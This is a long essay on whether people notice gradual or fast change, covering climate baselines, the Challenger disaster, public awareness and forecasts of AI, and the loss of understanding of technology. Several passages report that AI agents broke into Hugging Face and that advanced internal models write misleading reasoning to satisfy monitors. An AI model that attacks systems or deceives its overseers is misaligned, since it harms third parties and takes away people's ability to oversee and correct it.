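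However, people who stop tweeting about the weather haven't necessarily stopped noticing it. Tweets about other subjects became gloomier in the same extreme temperatures, and this effect had not faded after five to ten years. People evidently still felt the weather but no longer found it remarkable. If asked, they might have said that winters were different when they were children. The study is good evidence that a change can drop out of conversation within a few years, which matters for politics, but weaker evidence that people become unaware of it. Moore and colleagues add that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way.

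Organisations can get used to warning signs too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttles' booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas should not have damaged them at all. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

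The engineers had noticed, measured and reported the damage, but they had stopped treating it as a departure from the design. When some of them objected the night before the launch because of the cold, their managers overruled them. One disaster cannot show how often organisations come to accept small faults, because those that do so without having an accident are unlikely to be studied. But it shows that careful records are not enough if people keep changing the standard they compare them with.

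### What restores noticing

Simple changes in presentation can correct some of these errors. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth to students as cases doubling every three days instead of growing by 26% a day, the median guess rose from 15,000 to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct one, 30 days. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people estimated much more accurately from charts with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

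Slow changes can be easier to recognize when people see the answer to a yes-or-no question instead of a gradually changing number. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed people 80 years of winters in a fictional town. One group saw a chart of average winter temperatures, and the other saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lake group rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature group. With data from real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

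The lake charts seem to work partly by making people see a sudden shift that isn't there. In a further experiment, the researchers generated lake and temperature data without a sudden shift, but 73% of people who saw a lake chart thought it contained one, against 56% of those who saw a temperature chart. People who perceived a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher. Because the lake charts can mislead people about the shape of a slow change, Liu and colleagues suggest showing both kinds of chart together where possible. They don't know whether the effect lasts, since participants looked at one chart for a couple of minutes and did not live through the winters.

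Even the temperature chart made people rate the impact higher than a group who had seen no climate data did. This is a reason to doubt that whole societies will miss changes the way people do in the laboratory. Participants in the photograph experiment had to rely on memory, and could probably have found nearly every change by laying the two pictures side by side. A modern country has thermometers, catch records, old newspapers and statisticians, so its citizens don't have to rely on memory to know what the sea was like in 1950.

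Knowledge and experience also help. In a survey of hundreds of British residents about ten local bird species, younger people were generally worse at recognising how bird numbers had changed, but those who knew more about nature and spent more time in it could make up the difference (*Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome*, Anthropocene Magazine, 2020). For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds in England. More experienced people did not give significantly different answers about the current, greatest or ideal numbers of six species. The sample was small, but they calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too slight to matter much in practice. Pauly's original complaint was about experts, so this is fairly direct evidence that it does not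 apply to all of them.

Records have weaknesses too, especially if they contain judgements instead of measurements. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese written accounts of droughts and floods between 1470 and 1900 with evidence from tree rings. One account from October 1746, for example, reports that a river had risen higher "than in previous years". The researchers sorted each year into one of five classes from severely dry to severely wet, and the two sources agreed in only 39% of the years they could compare. The match improved when they judged each year's tree rings against a moving window of 20 to 40 years, about one human generation, instead of the whole period. This suggests the chroniclers recorded how unusual the weather seemed to people of their own time.

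The effect was modest. Using the best window improved a weak correlation by about 5% over the whole period, and by about 20% on average within shorter stretches. Tree rings are also an imperfect guide to rainfall, so they must account for some of the disagreement. A rain gauge would not have had the chroniclers' bias, but people still have to interpret its readings. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, an earlier study, found that people were no better at continuing a growing series of numbers when they saw more of it. A society with a century of good data could still misjudge where a curve was heading if nobody calculated it.

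### Whether a fast change could go unnoticed

Most of the evidence on how people miss changes is about slow changes, but an intelligence explosion would be fast. Anyone who predicts that AI will transform the world within a few years and that people will hardly notice has to explain why they would miss such a fast change. The explanation depends largely on which kind of failure to notice they mean.

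| Reason for missing a change | AI changes the world over decades | An explosion compresses decades into a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow to see | Likely, because each year resembles the last | Unlikely, except for delayed effects such as fading skills |
| Too fast to follow | Unlikely | Likely for individual changes and for the rise in pace |
| Out of sight | Possible | Possible, especially before companies release the results |
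| Too familiar | Likely, given years to get used to each step | Less likely, unless people adjust to technology much faster than to weather |

The Twitter study gives a rough idea of how much speed matters, if we assume that people compare technology with what they knew four years earlier. Nobody has measured this, and people may well get used to a device they handle every day much sooner than to a warm week in March. If what they are judging doubles every ten years, it will always seem about 1.3 times its normal level, which is easy to overlook. If it doubles every year, it will seem 16 times its normal level, which hardly anyone could miss. But the ratio will stay at 16 as long as the doubling continues, so people might feel that technology was changing at a steady pace even though each year's addition was twice the last.

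Speed makes less difference to whether people notice a change when it happens out of sight. In the early stages of an intelligence explosion, software would improve on a company's own computers, and outsiders would learn of it only from the company, its staff or its products. Rapid improvement could even be easier to hide than slow improvement, because fewer people would have time to leak it. Secrecy is therefore a better explanation than psychology for how the public might miss the start of an explosion. Secrecy would fail once the results reached shops, hospitals and armies, unless the owners could disguise the results too.

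In a slow change, such as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could know about every step without noticing their combined effect. In a fast change, they would know that the world was changing enormously but lose track of the particular changes, and they would have a more obvious reason to ask for a pause.

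## Whether people are noticing what AI changes

People can notice that AI is changing the world and still misjudge how much, fail to predict what comes next, or do nothing about it. Critics who call the public oblivious usually have evidence for one of these failures and assume the rest. In the United States, at least, nearly everyone has heard about AI, and most people think it is moving too fast. People, including most experts, have been much worse at forecasting AI's progress than at noticing it.

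### Knowing that AI is there

Late in 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used a product with AI in the past seven days. As Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked the same people about voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. That week, 99% had used at least one of the six, and 83% at least four. Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it.

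That figure depends on counting a weather app as AI, and someone checking the forecast may reasonably not think of it that way. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a fairer test, because people talk to them and get an answer. Of those who said they had used no AI, 35% had used a voice assistant that week, as had 47% of those who were unsure. Together, these voice assistant users make up about a quarter of all adults (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.14 × 0.47 ≈ 0.24), which is still a lot of people but far fewer than 64%.

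Even these people knew they owned a talking speaker, but they didn't realize it used AI. This could still matter, because someone who doesn't connect their satnav, film recommendations and shopping results with AI may underestimate how much AI does altogether. It is, however, a much smaller failure than not noticing that the world has changed.

More recent polls show that awareness is high. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Of these adults, 96% had heard at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. About three in ten named chatbots as the first technology that AI brought to mind, while 8% named robots or science fiction and only 3% named search engines.

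Yet Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. People seem to recognise AI mostly when they are chatting with it. These are also people's own reports of what they have heard, and someone can hear a lot about AI and still know very little about it.

### Judging how much has changed

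When Pew asked Americans about the speed of AI, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. These answers show that most people think something significant is happening. But they are opinions about whether the pace is good, and someone could think AI was moving too fast while being aware of only a tenth of the real progress.

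A question with a factual answer is a better test of whether people are noticing. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 36% of Americans think China is ahead of the United States in developing AI, while 12% think the reverse. Another 18% think the two are about equal, and 33% aren't sure. The strongest models come from American companies, so the most popular answer is probably wrong. But some respondents may have been thinking of factories, and China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

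*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by Colleen McClain and Eugenie Park (2026), gives the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, AI went from getting long multiplication wrong to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

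So people may have reacted to the arrival of chatbots but hardly at all to their improvement. Or the survey question may not be able to detect their reaction, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could not give a stronger answer in 2026, even if they had become much more worried.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggests in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that later advances in AI might make less of an impression because people quickly get used to each one. People were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph, he writes, and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel; "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expects this to continue through the arrival of superintelligence, which he thinks will feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it.

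Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that most people are not used to AI at all. They are busy, so they take only the easiest benefits and don't notice how much they are missing. He said even he had not found time to work out everything OpenAI's o3 model could do. He agreed with Altman that people adjust quickly to strange things, but thought the world looked so normal in 2025 largely because few people knew what had become possible.

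Altman thinks people have seen what AI can do and stopped being impressed, while Mowshowitz thinks they have never seen it. Pew's figures support Mowshowitz for about half the country, since 51% of American adults don't use chatbots and can hardly have got used to them. Only 18% feel very or extremely confident using one. Altman may well be right about people who use AI every day, and Mowshowitz allows that the claim is at least plausible for Altman's own readers. The disagreement matters in practice because a demonstration might surprise someone who had never tried a recent model but would do little for someone who was bored with it.

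### When machines pass the test

People could also underestimate progress by raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets the old one. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. This shifting standard may explain some of Gallup's result. For example, navigation apps use methods derived from one that AI researchers developed in the 1960s to plan a robot's routes, but these methods work so reliably that few people still call them AI.

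Sometimes raising the standard is the right response. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but could do nothing except play chess. The better conclusion was that chess didn't require general intelligence and so was a poor test of it, not that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

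The Turing test is a similar case. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Many people replied that the test measures how easily people are fooled. Critics had been saying this since the 1960s, when some users of a very simple program called ELIZA felt that it understood them, so it was not an excuse invented to dismiss the new result.

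Revising a test is therefore fair only if the reason would have counted against the test before any machine passed it. People often said that AI could only solve problems with known answers and that finding something new would be much harder, which was a reasonable distinction to draw in advance. AI then settled open problems in 2026, so anyone who now wants a still higher standard in mathematics needs a reason that applies whether a person or a machine did the work.

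### Forecasting what comes next

The best evidence that people underestimated AI comes from forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. He finds that the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

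| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
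| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, was the worst. In December 2024, they expected the predicted event to take about thirty years, and it took less than two. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

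These misses are not independent, however. AI started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His own early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. If others did the same, one wrong guess explains several of the misses in the table, and a slowdown over the next 18 months could make the same forecasters look too optimistic. Todd also blames linear thinking. On the curve that AI scores tend to follow, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

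AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026, and four of them had failed. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

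Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones, so exaggeration was likely. The two records are compatible, because a famous person can promise far too much by a certain date while a panel of careful forecasters expects too little. Amodei's prediction was too early, but it had some basis, since AI's share of approved code at his company, Anthropic, had passed 80% by May 2026.

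Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So people who judged AI by their own street and workplace, and saw little difference, may not have missed anything. AI's abilities had changed enormously but hadn't yet changed much of the world.

People inside the companies may also recognize what is coming earlier because they see more of it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All the researchers at leading AI companies regularly discussed the possibility that AI would improve itself. Academics had often given it little thought, and one said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher attributed the difference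 to watching confident objections fail year after year.

Some of the interviewees themselves gave a less charitable explanation. Companies gain from exaggerating because they need investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Todd's comparison suggests that the believers have been closer to the truth so far.

### Acting on it

Americans have begun to use their power over AI. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

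These votes are strong evidence against the idea that people only watch. But they were about buildings, which are easy to see, so they are little evidence of whether people have noticed what the models can do. A town can keep a data centre out, but the company can train the same model somewhere else.

Lawsuits deal more directly with the models. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. In November, California sued the company over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Courts mostly respond to harm that somebody has already noticed, so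 they offer little protection against changes that go unnoticed.

Governments and researchers have also given plenty of warning. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios). Altman has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

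This evidence makes it hard to argue that inattention stops people from correcting AI's course. The people with the most direct control over AI have noticed what it is changing, and so has most of the public, yet the response has been modest. OpenAI has adopted safety rules that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Pew found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. This distrust can push people to organise or convince them that organising is pointless.

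### What companies keep hidden

People can't notice a model that a company has never shown them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Some employees want the companies to keep future models for internal use, while others want them to stop training new ones.

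The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't measure the gap, but some of the gap's effects are public. Unreleased models helped to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results, and they carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore learn about hidden models when a company announces a success or can't conceal an accident, and they wouldn't learn this way about a model that quietly helped to design its successor.

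The companies may not see everything either. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. If this became common, employees could have full access to a model and still not know what it was doing.

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release AI that could do AI research. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. But in the detailed results, only ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep the systems internal. Four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture. Even adding the six to the ten doesn't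 give 17, so it is safer to say that about half expected secrecy.

The reasons are more useful than the count, because the sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and some of the 25 who agreed came through personal recommendations. Twelve interviewees said that releasing a model would help competitors. Ten pointed out that computers serving customers can't do research at the same time, and one guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten thought, however, that companies would have to release their models to earn money and keep investors happy. A start-up founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year.

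One doctoral student predicted a compromise, in which companies would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. If companies do this, customers will see steady improvement but be unable to tell how far they are behind the largest models. Mills describes something similar, but her sources talk mainly about safety, while the interviewees of 2025 talked more about competition and cost. Anthropic told her in reply that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

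### Vinge's signs

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described what people might notice as superhuman intelligence approached. He used "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human takes over progress and human predictions fail. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

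Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. As of 2026, AI has reached high-level work such as programming and mathematical research. But Vinge also expected real technological unemployment, and overall employment has barely changed.

Vinge thought radical ideas would become commonplace faster and faster. Early in his career they had taken decades to spread, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. A recent example is the July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that AI would soon make the kind of progress in mathematics that it has now made. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but it came true in about fourteen months. One example is weak evidence, though, and the internet would have made ideas spread faster even without progress in AI. Vinge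 also joked that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

He also predicted that everybody would be talking about the singularity and it would still surprise them, perhaps even the researchers who set it off. This is close to the situation in 2026. Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, thousands of experts have studied it, and Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at the companies that made them. Being familiar with a possible event evidently doesn't make people good at predicting when it will happen.

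Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complicated design work. They would enjoy a golden age of powerful machines that never "woke up". Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but the cause was heat. Manufacturers switched to chips that do many calculations at once, which turned out to suit neural networks very well.

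Vinge's list describes 2026 fairly well, but it is too vague to be a test. He didn't specify how many jobs had to disappear or how fast ideas had to spread, and every sign he listed could appear without superintelligence following. By now, someone watching for his signs would have good reason to pay attention but no way to tell whether superintelligence was one year away or thirty.

### Making the change visible

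More precise signs would need figures that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 warning described how progress might speed up tenfold, want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require the companies to report certain indicators. Useful indicators might include the share of research that AI leads and the gap between the strongest internal model and the strongest public one. Reporting that gap would provide a measurement of something Mills's sources could only describe in words.

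Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed liked transparency, but the interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response from governments or developers when a company crosses them. A forecaster among them explained that red lines are difficult because the more concrete one is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about.

Indicators can also mislead. AI's share of the code at Anthropic has grown much faster than the company's progress, so it would have been a very poor measure of the intelligence explosion. Companies would also learn which numbers alarmed regulators and could organise their work to keep those numbers low. Tracking several indicators that are hard to manipulate at the same time would be better than relying on one.

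Auditors could examine the evidence behind the numbers, as METR did at Anthropic, although the company redacted most of the key evidence from the published report. An auditor could instead show everything to a regulator and publish only a summary, but the public would then have to trust both the auditor and the regulator. Access would also not be enough if models learned to disguise their reasoning from whoever was reading it.

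The results also have to mean something to people who aren't experts. The experiment with frozen lakes showed that yes-or-no facts tend to make more impression than gradual trends, and some of Field's interviewees suggested milestones of this kind, such as the day a company no longer needs its researchers. That milestone would be easy to understand, but it would come far too late to be a warning. An earlier one, such as the first model that AI had trained without human help, would leave more time to respond, but companies could argue for months about what counted as help.

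Even a good reporting system could be too slow. Today, a company's quarterly figures give outsiders a fairly current picture. If progress became ten times faster, each report would cover as much progress as now happens in two and a half years, and the latest figures could be badly out of date before a legislature had scheduled a hearing. Auditors working full-time inside the company could notice the acceleration within days, but that would help only if they were allowed to immediately tell someone with the power to stop the work.

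## Losing understanding of the world one lives in

People can notice a new technology without understanding it. Writers were predicting a general loss of understanding decades before the first electronic computer. They differed on who would stop understanding what, and some of the losses they described are much more harmful than others.

### Forster's Machine and Weber's streetcar

In *The Machine Stops*, the novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined people who live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, plays them music and connects them with their friends. The Machine's designers left full instructions before they died, but their successors each mastered only a portion, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

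Forster's people do notice when things go wrong. When they hear gasping sounds in the music, they complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which also handles complaints about itself. Then they get used to the gasps, and later to bath water that stinks. When their beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Soon afterwards the whole system fails, and the people who depend on it die.

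The people in Forster's story have lost the ability to repair the machine that keeps them alive, which is about as bad as a loss of understanding could get. But Forster assumes that for generations nobody would be curious or frightened enough to put the instructions back together, and that assumption most needs an argument. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a later story, John W. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), in which a race much like humans declines under a machine's care and starts treating it as a god. The machine leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again. Unlike Forster, Campbell assumed that a dependent population could relearn what it had lost.

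The sociologist Max Weber thought this kind of ignorance was already normal in 1917. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation* that year, he told his audience that unless they were physicists, they had no idea what set a streetcar in motion. They didn't need to know, because they could count on it to move. He said a hunter in a society without machines knows incomparably more about his tools. He also bet that the economists in the hall would nearly all give different answers if asked how money can buy things.

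According to Weber, science had given individuals "the knowledge or belief that if one but wished one could learn" about the conditions they lived under, but it had not given them better knowledge of those conditions. He called the result disenchantment, because people no longer thought they were dealing with mysterious forces.

This is still one of the best replies to anyone alarmed by how little people know about their gadgets. It is plainly true of the streetcar, since a passenger could take a course in electrical engineering. It was less clearly true of money, because Weber said that the experts disagreed about how it worked. A passenger could learn about streetcars, vaccines or sewage treatment, but nobody has time to learn about everything they rely on.

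The comparison with the hunter also overstates how much the hunter understands. He can make and mend a bow, but he can't explain why bent wood springs back. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc. The process removes cyanide, but the women follow it because it is the custom. Skipping a step might do no visible harm for years, so they could hardly work out the reason from experience.

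An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) suggests how such techniques can arise. People took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person could see some of the previous person's settings. The wheels got considerably faster from one person to the next, but people's understanding of what made them fast did not improve. So people have probably depended on things that nobody understands for as long as they have had technology.

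### Three kinds of loss

"People no longer understand the world" can mean that one person doesn't understand something that others do, or that no single person understands all of it, although a group could explain it between them. It can also mean that nobody understands it, even if all the experts combine what they know.

Weber's streetcar, a modern power grid and the drug modafinil, which keeps people awake, illustrate the difference.

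| | A typical user understands it | One expert understands it | All the experts together understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streetcar of 1917 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power grid | No | Only in part | Mostly, but sometimes only after a failure |
| Modafinil | No | Only in part | Only in part: they know that it works, but not fully why |

A streetcar passenger's ignorance of the motor does little harm as long as the company employs someone who can repair it. People have long depended on experts, and they benefit greatly from it. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers start using less, although hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. Requiring everyone to understand the tin market before buying a can would make people much poorer without teaching them much.

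Scientists depend on one another in the same way. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked every part of it. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

This arrangement works only if outsiders can tell who the experts are and the experts have reasons to be honest. A patient who doesn't know pharmacology, for example, needs a regulator that employs pharmacologists. It also helps if people know what they don't know, but they tend to be bad at that. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying, and Weber's streetcar passengers might well have done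 the same if he had asked them to explain the streetcar.

Divided knowledge can fail when a problem crosses the boundaries between experts. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into trees, and the local utility's operators didn't realise how serious the problem was because their alarm software had stopped working. The final stage of the collapse took about seven minutes. Specialists in software, vegetation and transmission could together explain the blackout, but not in time to prevent it, and a joint American and Canadian task force published its final report eight months later.

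Pooling knowledge isn't enough to explain how modafinil works. The American prescribing information has stated for years that the drug's mechanism is unknown, although clinical trials show that it works and how often it causes side effects. Trials can be a good substitute for an explanation, but they are less reliable for detecting harms that are rare or delayed, or that affect people the researchers left out.

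Thalidomide shows how much harm that weakness can do. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before doctors made the connection and the company withdrew it in late 1961. Scientists didn't find the protein through which it does the damage until 2010. Regulators could ban it for pregnant women without that explanation, but only after somebody noticed the pattern, which better tests would have revealed sooner. Finding the protein let chemists design new cancer drugs that act on it.

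Nobody ever understood modafinil, but understanding can also be lost. One of the clearest examples is a secret material for American nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which the government stopped making in 1989. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the government needed more, it had few records of the process and almost all the staff had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the results were still wrong. They eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that the workers who made it hadn't known was essential.

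Fogbank resembles Forster's story on a small scale, because the experts were gone and the remaining instructions were incomplete. But the government needed the material badly enough to pay to relearn how to make it, and its engineers succeeded within about a decade. A society that has lost its understanding of something can often recover it, provided people don't depend on that thing to stay alive in the meantime.

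### Knowing how it works and not what it does

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb understood how it worked, but Günther Anders (1957) argued in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* that neither they nor anyone else knew what they were doing, because people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine. He thought that people feel less held back as the deed gets larger. A person can repent of one murder, he wrote, and may be able to imagine ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

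Anders had developed the idea in his 1956 book *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, calls it the Promethean gap, the gap between what people can produce with technology and the harm they can imagine it doing. According to Against the Current (2026), runaway technology such as AI and robotics has driven much of the recent interest in Anders.

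Some evidence suggests that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds made almost no difference. The study was about birds rather than people, and the payments were hypothetical. Arithmetic can partly correct for this, since an official who can't picture 100,000 deaths can still treat them as ten times worse than 10,000. But military planners in Anders's day counted deaths carefully and went on building bombs.

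Anders was especially hostile to leaving the bomb to specialists. He argued that once people believe every problem belongs to somebody's field, "not permitted to meddle" soon becomes "not needing to", and they don't feel the fear they should. He insisted that politicians and generals were no more competent than anyone else, because their imaginations were just as limited. That goes too far, since some people know much more than others about fallout and missiles. But knowing what a bomb would do doesn't qualify anyone to decide for everyone that the risk is worth taking.

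In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt, who had once been married to Anders, thought science might be reaching results that people could use but never put into words. In a passage that Aphelis sets beside Anders's essay, she wrote that people might become permanently unable "to think and speak about the things which nevertheless we are able to do" and would then need machines to think and speak for them. If know-how and thought had separated for good, people would be "thoughtless creatures at the mercy of every gadget which is technically possible".

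Arendt saw this loss of understanding as a political problem, because citizens decide things together by talking. On her account, scientists lose understanding too, since being able to manipulate an equation doesn't count as understanding. She wrote about the loss conditionally and didn't claim that it had definitely happened.

She may have underestimated how much people can say about a technology without understanding the science behind it. In the years after she wrote, parents across America argued about nuclear tests because radioactive strontium was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. They didn't need to understand quantum mechanics to do so. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Her fear applies better to a technology whose effects are as hard to describe as its workings.

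In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argues that familiar technologies often rearrange ordinary life, but that nobody has the job of asking how. People divide technology into making, which is a job for engineers, and using, which seems to need no thought because one just picks up a tool and puts it down again. Winner describes a driver who sees a neighbour walking down the street and tries to invite him to dinner. The driver honks and shouts, but the neighbour can't hear, and the driver has to move on when another car honks from behind. Knowing how engines work, or even knowing the traffic laws, does not explain why driving has made it hard to greet a neighbour.

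Winner called the general condition technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. Societies adopt new technologies because they are efficient or convenient, and discover their other effects only afterward. The engineers who developed television didn't intend it to become a babysitter, and few people in the 1930s would have believed that Americans would eventually watch it for seven hours a day. Winner rejected the view that technology simply determines what happens to people. He thought they have real choices along the way, and was puzzled by how willingly they failed to make them.

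Sometimes, however, people saw what a technology was doing and failed to stop it. The historian Peter Norton recounts in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition in 1923 for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. They understood quite well what cars were doing to their streets, but the motor industry campaigned against them and voters rejected the proposal. Some effects, like television's, were also hard for anyone to predict, so people could miss them even while paying attention.

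Winner and Anders found a weakness in the usual defence of relying on experts. A streetcar passenger doesn't need to understand the motor because an engineer does. But there may be no expert on what streetcars will do to a city over fifty years, in which case nobody would understand those effects.

### Too fast and too tangled

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), accepts in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He worries more that they may understand it only long after it has finished its work, when their criticism is useless.

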